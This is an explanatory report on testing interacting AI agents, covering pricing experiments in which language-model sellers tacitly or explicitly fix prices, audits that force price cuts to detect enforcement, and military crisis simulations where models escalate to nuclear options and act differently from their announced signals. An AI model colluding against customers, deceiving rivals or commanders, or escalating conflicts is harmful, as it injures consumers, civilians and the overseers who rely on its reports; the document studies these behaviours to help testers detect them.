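Keppo and colleagues varied the conditions in the formula one at a time and ran each condition ten times. Their agents used an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, and usually its rivals' prices, but was not told how demand worked. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and myopic agents a factor of 0. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

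With two sellers, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Two patient agents settled at 1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price, and two myopic agents settled at the competitive price. A patient agent paired with a myopic one averaged 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price.

Strictly, the formula predicts no collusion in that last pairing, since an agent that gives no weight to future profit will always cheat if doing so raises its immediate profit. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. The best one-round reply to 1.65 is about 1.55, but charging 1.60 instead lowers the myopic agent's profit by only about 1%, which an agent that has to guess at demand could easily overlook. Part of the 10% may therefore reflect imprecise pricing rather than collusion.

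When only one of two patient agents could see the other's prices, the average price was 1.58, or 7% above the competitive price. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices held its own at about 1.60, and the other found that it could safely charge 1.55. This fits the model well, since a seller is most tempted to cheat when its rival can't see its prices.

Unequal patience and unequal data removed a smaller share of the price rise with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which the researchers ran five times per condition. Two patient agents priced 57% above the competitive level. Prices were still 36% above it with unequal patience and 42% above it with unequal data. These differences weaken collusion, but a regulator could not rely on them to prevent it.

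The published percentages need correcting for markets with more than two sellers. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns use the competitive price for the actual number of sellers.

| Patient sellers | Rounds to settle | Average price | Published rise | Competitive price for this number | Rise above it |
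|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Did not settle | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

The price for five sellers is the lowest any of them charged in the final round, so even 15% understates what customers paid on average. With three sellers, the agents did best, charging exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size. That price is 2.00, so they may simply have agreed on a round number.

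Collusion weakened with four and five sellers because the agents struggled to find a common price without talking, not because they lacked patience. For the demand in this experiment, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from about 0.39 with two sellers to 0.62 with five. The agents had a discount factor of 0.95, so they could have sustained the monopoly price if they had reached it. In their written reasoning, the five agents often worried about being undercut.

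Other agents have colluded in a market with four sellers. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three agents repeatedly undercut each other and then raised their prices again, but four agents settled at the highest price allowed after 74 rounds and stayed there. A large number of sellers makes collusion harder, but four is not enough to rule it out.

### Mixing algorithms and mixing models

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient language-model agent with a Q-learning agent, a simpler program that learns by trial and error. The Q-learning agent keeps a table of how profitable each price has been after each combination of last-round prices, and usually picks the price with the best entry. They first trained two Q-learning agents against each other until their choices stopped changing, then matched one with the language model for up to 1,000 rounds. They let the Q-learning agent keep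 learning in half of the runs and froze its table in the other half.

The pair's prices never settled. The lowest price in the final round averaged 2% above the competitive price with the frozen program and 8% with the learning one. In one run, the language model held its price at 1.59 and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation. The program's prices kept jumping because its table reflected what had worked against a different opponent, and the language model eventually cut its price to 1.51 to match. Keeping a high price now is worthwhile only if it makes the rival more likely to charge a high price later, and the language model had little evidence that it did.

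Two different kinds of algorithm can collude, but these two had little chance to adapt to each other. The frozen program could not change, and the learning one had only 1,000 rounds, although the researchers had required 100,000 rounds without a change before they counted its training as finished. Collusion can be easier with a more predictable program. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. By the third round, the language model was matching the rule's price exactly. The two split the sales, so the rule kept raising its price, and both reached the highest price allowed in round 21.

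Mixing model sizes had almost no effect on the final price. Keppo and colleagues paired their usual agent with a 14-billion-parameter version of the same model, and prices still settled 21% above the competitive level, though this took 458 rounds instead of 195. The larger model changed its price less often, which gave the smaller one a steadier price to follow. Once the smaller model had settled on a price between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one priced just below it, at about 1.75, and the collusion continued. The two models also came from the same family and received the same kind of prompt, so they probably interpreted each other's prices in similar ways.

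Real competitors are more likely to use models from different companies. Lee put four sellers in a market using cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with each model's reasoning set to the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit they could have made by charging monopoly prices instead of competitive ones. Sellers captured 72% when all four used Google's Gemini and 24% when all four used DeepSeek. With OpenAI's model they captured none, but customers did not benefit, because prices usually drifted above the monopoly level.

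Mixing these models did not reliably reduce collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured 92% of the extra profit, more than either model did in a single-model market. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers captured 73%. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive outcome.

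Gemini raised prices in these mixtures because it started high. It opened at 3.00 every time, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, lowered its price for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped adjusting. Its partners could settle at slightly lower prices and earn more than it did. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller did so 18% of the time.

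That is a weak punishment, and it shows a limit of the formula, which assumes that sellers cheat whenever cheating pays. Agents that are slow to cheat can keep prices high without any credible threat of punishment. The formula can identify markets in which even calculating agents could sustain collusion, but collusion may still occur in markets that fail its test.

### What to examine in a market

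Someone assessing a market can start with the features below. Several are about the agents themselves, so the assessor will need access to the agents' prompts and data feeds as well as to prices.

| Feature | Collusion is easier when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Sellers can answer a price cut within hours or days | A shorter delay k makes δ^k larger; at 0.9 a month, the example allows six months |
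| Visibility of prices | Every seller can see its rivals' current and past prices | Unequal data cut the price rise from 22% to 7% in Keppo and colleagues' main experiment |
| Steadiness of demand | A sudden loss of sales probably means that a rival has cheated | A higher chance of detection, ρ, lowers the threshold |
| Gain from a price cut | Orders are small and customers slow to switch | D is closer to C; one very large contract would have the opposite effect |
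| Cost of a price war | Competitive profits are far below collusive ones | A larger C − N makes punishment hurt more |
| Agents' goals | Every prompt asks for long-run profit | Pairing a patient agent with a myopic one cut the price rise from 22% to 10% |
| Turnover of sellers | The same sellers expect to meet for years | A 5% monthly chance that the market breaks up lowers 0.9 to 0.855 and the six-month limit to four |
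| Number of sellers | There are two or three | The threshold rises with each seller, and five of Keppo and colleagues' agents never settled; four of Lee's Claude sellers did |
| Mix of algorithms | Agents respond to each other's prices in predictable ways | A language model reached the top price with a simple rule but never settled with a Q-learning program |
| Opening prices | At least one agent starts high and soon stops adjusting | Adding Gemini sellers to a DeepSeek market raised the captured profit from 24% to 73% |
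| Human approval | Agents can change prices without waiting for a person | Waiting for approval lengthens the delay before a seller can punish a cheat |

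## Testing pricing and trading agents in simulated markets

Agents may not collude even in a market that allows it, so the agents need testing as well as the market. Researchers test them in simulated markets simple enough to work out what competing sellers and a cartel would each charge. They run the agents for a few hundred rounds and compare the resulting prices with those two benchmarks. The closer the prices are to the cartel's, the more customers would overpay. To find out why prices are high, researchers run another experiment in which they make one agent undercut the others and watch how the others respond.

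### Two benchmarks and a score

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested pricing programs in a market that many later researchers have reused. In the version with two sellers, each unit costs 1 to make, and a customer buys from one of the sellers or from neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of the customers is:

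q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 2 stands for the quality of the products. The 0.25 reflects how different the products are, and a smaller number would mean that a price cut attracts more customers. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing.

A seller acting alone earns the most when (p − 1)(1 − q) = 0.25. Both sellers meet this condition at 1.473, the competitive price. If they instead choose one price to maximise their joint profit, the condition becomes (p − 1)(1 − 2q) = 0.25, because together they lose only the customers who stop buying, not those who switch between them. This gives a monopoly price of 1.925. About 6% of customers buy nothing at the competitive price, compared with 27% at the monopoly price.

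The collusion index measures how far the observed price lies from the competitive price towards the monopoly price:

collusion index = (observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

In the earlier example, where the competitive price is 5.33 and the monopoly price is 7, a price of 6.5 scores (6.5 − 5.33)/(7 − 5.33), or 0.70. The two patient agents that Keppo and colleagues tested in Calvano's market settled at a price of 1.80, which scores 0.72.

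Testers can also calculate the index from profits, and the two versions can differ. At a price of 6.5, each seller in the example earns 24.75, which is 0.91 of the way from the competitive profit of 22.22 to the monopoly profit of 25. At a price of 8, the price index rises to 1.60, but the profit index falls to 0.64 because many customers have left. Sellers with a price index well above 1 are making a mistake, although their customers pay even higher prices than a perfect cartel would charge.

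### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, even when costs, demand and the number of sellers varied. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of programs and got a price index of 0.73 and a profit index of 0.86.

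Each pair of programs needed 2.5 million rounds. A shop that changed its price hourly would take 285 years to complete them, so economists had reason to doubt that such programs would collude in practice.

Language models are already trained when they enter a simulated market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) ran pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, wrote down plans for the next round and set a price. The agents were not told how demand worked or that their rival was an AI, and they could communicate only through their prices.

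The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both included the goal of maximising long-run profit. One added a warning against doing anything that would undermine profit, and the other added a remark that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Agents given the remark charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, an index of 0.48. Agents given the warning charged much more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. Neither set mentions collusion, so a compliance officer would find little in them to object to.

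When Fish and colleagues gave each seller a different set of instructions, the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A firm that expects its rival to use the other set therefore has a reason to choose the one that mentions undercutting.

Telling agents that earlier profit is better than later profit barely changed the price, which went from 1.689 to 1.685. Keppo and colleagues found that myopic agents priced competitively, but their agents were told to give no weight to future profit. The two results are consistent because a mild preference for early profit still leaves plenty of room for collusion.

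In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the warning about profit. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70, but the profit index was 0.43. If every run had settled at 1.79, the profit index would have been 0.89, so many runs must have ended well away from the average price.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the GPT-4 runs to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the next price by 0.039 on average, or about 0.09 on the index. In a second experiment, sentences about undercutting lowered the next price by 0.038. Both experiments also erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure cannot explain why the effects went in opposite directions. Expecting a price war does make these agents charge more, but these experiments do not show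 whether their rivals would actually start one.

### Auctions, divided markets and securities

Bidders in an auction collude by bidding low, so collusion does not always appear as a high price. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. Competing bidders would bid the full value and earn nothing. Agents told that low bids mean higher profits earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round. Their profit index was 0.23, since each would have averaged 50% if both had bid almost nothing and shared the wins. Agents told that high bids win more auctions earned 0.6%.

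Sellers can also divide a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which language-model agents chose how much of several goods to produce, and each good's price depended on its total supply. The agents divided the goods between them. A tester should check the sellers' costs before calling this collusion, because competing firms would also specialise if each were better at making different goods.

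Traders in a securities market collude by trading less, because buying an underpriced asset aggressively pushes up its price. Researchers often study this in a model market where a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, other people trade at random, and a market maker sets the price from the total of all orders. In the standard version with two informed traders, each orders 0.71 units per unit of value when they compete. If they formed a cartel, each would order 0.53 units and earn an eighth more. Ren and colleagues report that language-model agents already trade with real money in live contests, but no one can calculate the competitive and cartel order sizes for a real exchange.

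Dou and colleagues studied Q-learning programs in this kind of market. According to Tran and Yu, the study found two ways the programs can reach cartel-like profits. When there is little random trading, a program can detect that a rival has traded too aggressively and punish it. When there is a lot of random trading, large orders sometimes lose money by bad luck, and the programs stop placing them before learning that they are profitable on average.

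Tran and Yu reproduced the second route. Their traders closed 86% of the gap between competition and the cartel, but when they made one trader order more, the other did not react, and the extra order was profitable. Programs that ignored future profit traded even less, although the threat of later punishment could not influence them. When there was little random trading, the rivals did react, but too weakly to make the larger order unprofitable.

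### When the agents can talk

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agent would serve which niche. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

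The messages in the first version are clear evidence of explicit collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers of interchangeable goods with equal costs would also charge the same price if they competed fully. The further the matched price is above the wholesale price, the stronger the evidence of collusion. Anthropic does not report which models played or how many games it ran.

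Similar agents can also set identical prices by independently making the same mistake. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. Similarity can also undermine cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another at the same time and did badly.

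In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by the testing company Andon Labs, each agent runs a whole vending machine business at the same location as its rivals. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 in one early contest, and that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Futurism describes this as a price-fixing cartel.

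Later Claude models varied in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models did, and that it also made less money. The improvement did not carry over to Fable 5, which, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, was the only model to start price collusion in the Arena when it faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. These models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which part of their training encouraged or discouraged cartels. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the suspected part.

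Agreements in the Arena can also be short-lived. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

The Arena's rules may encourage such betrayals. *Andon Labs*, a reference page that covers Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes instructions that threaten underperforming agents with shutdown after a year. An agent that has to outperform its rivals to survive gains little from a cartel that makes them all richer, but it can get ahead by breaking the agreement. The Arena shows that agents will propose and join cartels without being told to. It is less useful for predicting how long a cartel would last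 among firms that care about their own profits rather than their rank.

### Forcing an agent to cheat

Tran and Yu designed an audit to test whether anything would stop an agent from cheating. They copy a running market, including every agent's history and notes, and change one agent's price for a single round in the copy. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the tester makes one of them charge 1.63, a cut of 10%. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut, and its response is 1. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0.

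Language models choose their words partly at random, so the two markets might diverge even without the forced cut. Tran and Yu use the same random numbers in both to prevent this. When they ran two copies of the market without forcing a cut, models running on their own computers gave identical answers in both 94–98% of the time. The OpenAI model they accessed over the internet did so only 23–45% of the time, which makes its results noisier but does not bias them.

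A price cut is unprofitable if the rival matches it for just one round. With 100 customers, each seller earns 32.8 a round when both charge 1.81. A seller that alone cuts its price to 1.63 earns 36.7 that round, a gain of 3.9. If it returns to 1.81 in the next round while its rival charges 1.63, it earns only 23.0, a loss of 9.8 compared with what it earned before the cut.

But a response above 0 does not prove that the rival is punishing anyone, because a seller that cares only about this round's profit also lowers its price somewhat when its competitor does. In this market, it lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 of the competitor's cut. In the example, that would be about 0.08, compared with 0.18 for a full match. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than such a seller's response and the forced cut is unprofitable.

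They added three checks. The first uses placebo agents, which have no reason to collude because their instructions mention only the current round's profit. A pair of patient agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a price index of 1.86, which looks like extreme collusion, but the placebo version scored higher, at 2.16.

Placebos also cast doubt on a common way of detecting punishment from prices alone. Fish and colleagues found that a GPT-4 agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, moving by about 0.10 for each unit of change under the instructions that produced the highest prices. Tran and Yu found a larger response, 0.21, in a placebo agent built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

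Another check changes the currency unit by multiplying every price and cost by ten. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so sellers who respond to incentives should keep the same index. A pair of agents built on the open model Phi-4 scored 0.85 in the original currency, which looks like a near-perfect cartel, and −0.09 in the new one, which looks like competition. Their prices therefore depended on the size of the numbers. The change moved the index in six of the seven set-ups that Tran and Yu tested this way with their own instructions.

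The tests of trading agents varied the amount of random trading instead. One pair of agents scored −5.10 with little random trading and 1.37 with four times as much, because they hardly adjusted their orders to the market.

Finally, Tran and Yu tested agents known to punish cheating, to check that the audit would detect them. They told Qwen3-8B agents to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a round at the competitive price. Cheating lost money, and the agents' response was 1.72, compared with 1.3 for Calvano's Q-learning programs. The check was less successful for traders that could see only the total of all orders. These traders were told to punish cheating, but they often reacted to random orders and did not respond clearly to real cheating. The audit can also miss agents that punish only repeated cheating, because it makes an agent cheat for only one round.

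### Habit, deterrence and enforcement

Agents can earn cartel profits because of a habit that happens to suit the market, because each has learned not to cheat, or because each would punish the other for cheating. Tran and Yu produced all three behaviors by training Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, with reinforcement learning. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

| What the agent trained against | Profit compared with competition | Response to forced cheating | Does cheating pay? | Why profits are high |
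|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself, in trading | 1.15 times | 0 | Yes | Habit |
| A rival that copied its last price | 1.50 times | 0 | Yes | Deterrence |
| A rival that often undercut it | 1.49 times | 1.00 | No, for a 10% cut | Enforcement |

The trading agent learned to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. In a market with twice the standard amount of random trading, this was close to what a cartel would order. In the standard market, the same behavior scored −1.62, which means the agents traded far more aggressively than competitors should.

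The pricing agent in the second row learned to keep its price high because its training rival copied any cut in the next round. It settled on 2.00, twice its cost. But that rival never cut first, so the agent had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut. When it meets a copy of itself, both keep their prices high, although neither would punish a cut.

The agent in the third row faced a rival that cut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half of the rounds. A costly price war would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds, but the agent learned to match the cuts instead, which paid immediately. Two copies of this agent also settled at 2.00. Their prices and profits were indistinguishable from those of the deterred pair, but they matched a 10% cut in full, and the cut lost money.

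The agent learned only to cope with a cheating rival, but it began to enforce a cartel when it faced a copy of itself. This could happen in a real market if two competing firms bought the same pricing product. A developer who tested the agent only against its training rival would not have discovered this behavior.

The enforcement was fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and only narrowly in two of those. Price cuts of 20% lost money, but cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them, because the price of 2.00 was above the monopoly price and both sellers gained from lowering it slightly.

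Responding to cheating with a price war would have been worth learning, but the agents hardly ever tried it. In each of the nine runs, they used it between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response in ten and rewarded it as if the agent had chosen it, the agents in all four new runs learned to use it. In three of those runs, though, they mostly used it only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned the price war unaided in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience.

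These models were tiny, and larger ones can punish price cuts without special training. Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 with Fish and colleagues' instructions eight times, for 100 rounds each. On average, it fully matched a rival's forced 10% price cut. Only two of the eight runs settled at cartel-like prices, with indices of 0.75 and 0.88, and each seller in those runs earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. In one of them, an agent wrote in its notes that it aimed to preserve the "stable $1.81 focal equilibrium".

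Tran and Yu then rebuilt that run with one sentence changed, telling the agents to maximise only the current round's profit. The notes still contained a plan to match cuts, but the response fell from about 1 to 0.40, roughly that of a seller with no interest in punishment. This result comes from only four forced cuts in one run, which Tran and Yu had picked for its high prices. None of the other models they tested under ordinary instructions clearly enforced high prices, but they did not test the strongest models from other companies.

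### Does it matter why prices are high?

Keppo and colleagues argue that raised prices harm consumers however the agents arrive at them. They point out that even with human executives, no one can verify whether they keep prices high through careful strategy or rules of thumb, and that enforcement against tacit collusion is based on conduct. They also think measuring outcomes is the only feasible test at present, because no one can fully explain how a language model reaches a decision. Tran and Yu reply that an enforced cartel needs a different remedy from prices that are high because the agents have misread their market.

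Keppo and colleagues are right about harm. Customers who pay 2.00 lose the same amount whether the sellers are deterred or would punish a price cut, and a regulator who wants to know whether customers are overpaying needs only the price and a competitive benchmark. But Keppo and colleagues' claim about feasibility is too strong. A tester can force one agent to cut its price and see how a rival responds, without looking inside the model. The test does require a copy of the market, which a regulator would have to build from the firms' own agents and data.

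The cause of high prices affects what should be done about them. If agents keep prices high out of habit, or because each has learned not to cut them, a firm that cuts its price can keep the extra profit. Telling the firms this might be enough to bring prices down. If the rival's agent would match the cut, the firm loses money by acting alone, and someone has to change the rival's agent as well. Tran and Yu accept that this distinction is less sharp than for human cartels, since changing one sentence stopped GPT-5.2 from punishing.

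A sensible tester would use both the index and forced price cuts, starting with the index because it takes little compute. Forced cuts take roughly as many model calls as the original run, but they are worth doing even when the index is low. In one training run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, two copies of the agent settled near the competitive price, with an index of 0.08. Tran and Yu then held both copies' prices at twice their cost for eight rounds and forced one copy to cut its price. The other matched the cut in full and kept matching it. The agents would have defended a high price if they had reached one, so testers should start some runs from a high price.

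## Testing AI systems in simulated military crises

Unlike rival pricing agents, which do harm when they compete too little, rival military agents may do harm by competing too hard, and the best-known tests check for this.

Armed forces mainly use agents to gather information and suggest plans. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of connected agents developed with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets themselves. An older American project, Thunderforge, does more of the planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes it as a system for drafting plans and orders and testing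 courses of action in automated wargames. The US Army is also experimenting with planning software called COA-GPT, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

Opposing agents are most likely to meet directly in cyber defence, where a defender's software and an attacker's can end up on the same machine. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes an April 2026 exercise at the Pentagon on using AI for cyber defence. Drones may be the next setting for such encounters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone programmes under one command by October 2027. The plan covers uncrewed systems in general,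 so it is not evidence that groups of drones already coordinate through AI.

Much of this is still at the trial stage. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, cautions that agents have so far had rather limited effectiveness. But they are spreading quickly. A Pentagon intelligence security official quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, but expected governing them all to be nearly impossible.

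### Escalation, misled commanders and unauthorised truces

Interacting military agents could escalate a conflict, mislead their own commanders or coordinate a truce with opposing agents without their commanders' approval.

| Danger | Which agents interact | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Agents on opposing sides | Both sides, and civilians |
| Misled commander | Agents on the same side | Their own commander |
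| Unauthorised truce | Agents on opposing sides | One or both commanders |

A test for one of these dangers can miss the others. Agents that escalate may be honest with their commanders, so a test of honesty would not catch them. If a test measured only escalation, agents that had made an unauthorised truce would look restrained.

### How a crisis simulation works

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had the better nuclear forces and the other had the bigger army. Payne placed the two states in seven crises, including a race for mineral deposits and a dispute that nervous allies were watching.

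On each turn, a model first assesses the situation and how far it can trust its rival. It then predicts the rival's next action. Finally, it states what it intends to do, which Payne calls the signal, and separately chooses what it will actually do. Both sides choose at the same time.

The models choose from 30 options described in words, each with a number hidden from the models. Complete surrender is −95, a return to pre-crisis positions is 0, a full-scale conventional assault is 80, a limited nuclear strike is 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres is 1,000. The side that chooses the option with the higher number generally gains territory, and gains more when the gap is bigger. A big enough lead wins the game outright. Otherwise the game runs to a time limit.

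Payne also added accidents. When a model chooses an action at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that it is considering nuclear weapons, the simulation has a 5–15% chance of replacing that action with one that is one to three steps higher. A limited strike might become an attack on a base in the enemy's homeland. Only the side that had the accident learns that it was unintended.

### Nuclear weapons, deadlines and the missing concessions

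Each model took part in 14 games, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 (limited nuclear strike) or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Games in which it reached 850 (threat to destroy cities) or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Actions that matched its signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
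| Actions more forceful than its signal | 18% | 24% | 10% |
| Actions less forceful than its signal | 11% | 26% | 15% |

Payne reports that tactical nuclear use, meaning an action at 450 or above, occurred in 95% of the games. That figure may be too high, because two of the options above 450 are only threats. At 850 a state threatens the enemy's cities, and at 950 it gives a final warning. In one game Claude chose 850 partly because this meant "staying below actual nuclear use". Even so, the models turned to nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945.

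All-out nuclear war (1,000 on the escalation scale) was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. It did so in a scenario where, according to the prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. GPT-5.2 also reached 1,000 in two games, but only because accidents raised its choices of 950 and 725 to that level.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it reached 450 or higher in one of six appearances and lost all four games it played against other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 or higher in all eight appearances and won six. The average force of Claude's and Gemini's actions was about the same with or without a deadline.

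The deadline may not be the whole reason, because Payne used different crises for the games with and without deadlines. Those with deadlines included the threatened first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government. Payne also mentions earlier runs in which GPT-5.2 was told that survival required striking first, but held back as long as the simulation did not enforce the deadline. That supports the deadline explanation, but playing each crisis both with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test.

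Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. After one model took an action at the nuclear level, its opponent became less forceful on the next turn only 25% of the time.

The rules partly explain the models' complete refusal to back down. A state that acts less forcefully than its rival normally loses territory, and it gains nothing from a concession unless the rival reciprocates. Some prompts also included a warning that backing down would be disastrous. Leaders in a real crisis can trade concessions, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over missiles in Cuba and Turkey, but the simulation had no way to make such a deal binding. The refusal is still striking because the models sometimes escalated right after writing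 that further escalation could be catastrophic.

### Lying without escalating, and escalating without lying

Payne describes Claude as a cunning deceiver that kept its word when little was at stake and then broke it. When Claude's action was below 200, it matched its signal 84% of the time. When the action was between 200 and 500, it exceeded its signal 70% of the time.

The scoring exaggerates this contrast. Payne counts a signal as honest if the action falls within 50 points of it. Near the bottom of the scale, 50 points cover several steps, so a model that announces sanctions and then shells the border is still counted as honest. From 175 up to 950, every step is at least 75 points, so going even one step further than announced counts as dishonest. But some gaps were much too large for the scoring to explain. In one game, Claude announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175)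 and instead threatened the enemy's cities (850).

It is also unclear how much a false signal could achieve. According to Payne's appendix, a model sees its rival's signal only on the following turn, together with the rival's action, so a false signal cannot mislead a rival on the same turn and can only affect what it expects later.

These records show that lying and escalation are separate behaviours. When GPT-5.2 departed from its signals, it more often did less than it had announced than more, which is a kind of bluff without escalation. On the turn when an accident made its nuclear campaign an all-out war, it escalated honestly, because it had announced exactly the campaign it chose.

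*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) sorts agents' statements in a similar way, in a game about sustainability instead of war. An announced attack counts as an honest threat if the agent carries it out and as a bluff if it holds back. An agent can also name one target and attack another, or promise peace and then attack. About 44% of statements were false even when the agents did not have permission to lie, and 65% were false when they did. Most of the increase came from statements that named the wrong target, which rose from 17% to 34%. The researchers compared each statement with what the agent did a turn later, so some of the false statements may have been changes of mind.

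Testers who treat lying as a warning sign of escalation will miss agents that escalate openly, and testers who reward restraint may select agents that bluff. Tests should therefore record both deception and escalation.

### What makes simulated conflicts more likely

Researchers had found escalation in language models before Payne's study. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises a wargame that Rivera and colleagues ran that year between countries led by language models. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated early on, but they took peaceful actions more often than forceful ones, and nuclear strikes were rare outliers. Payne's models look far more aggressive, but this is not evidence of a trend, because Payne's games began in the middle of a crisis between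 nuclear powers and rewarded the more forceful side.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduces the problem to a single choice. In each period, two agents decide at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent does best if it alone attacks and worst if only the other does. Both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Chupilkin ran 80 games in each of four conditions, split equally among four models.

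| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents told that there are exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% |

Much of the increase with three agents may be arithmetic. If two independent agents start a war 65% of the time, adding a third with the same inclination would raise the figure to 79% without any agent becoming more aggressive. The effect of a known end is clearer, because an agent has no reason to keep the peace in the last period, which gives its rival less reason to do so in the period before, and so on back to the start. GPT-5.2's behaviour under Payne's deadlines is at least consistent with this.

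In both two-agent conditions with an unknown end, almost every war began in the first period, but agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards. The messages themselves therefore had little opportunity to prevent a war. The agents must have become more peaceful because they knew they would be able to talk, not because of anything the other side had told them.

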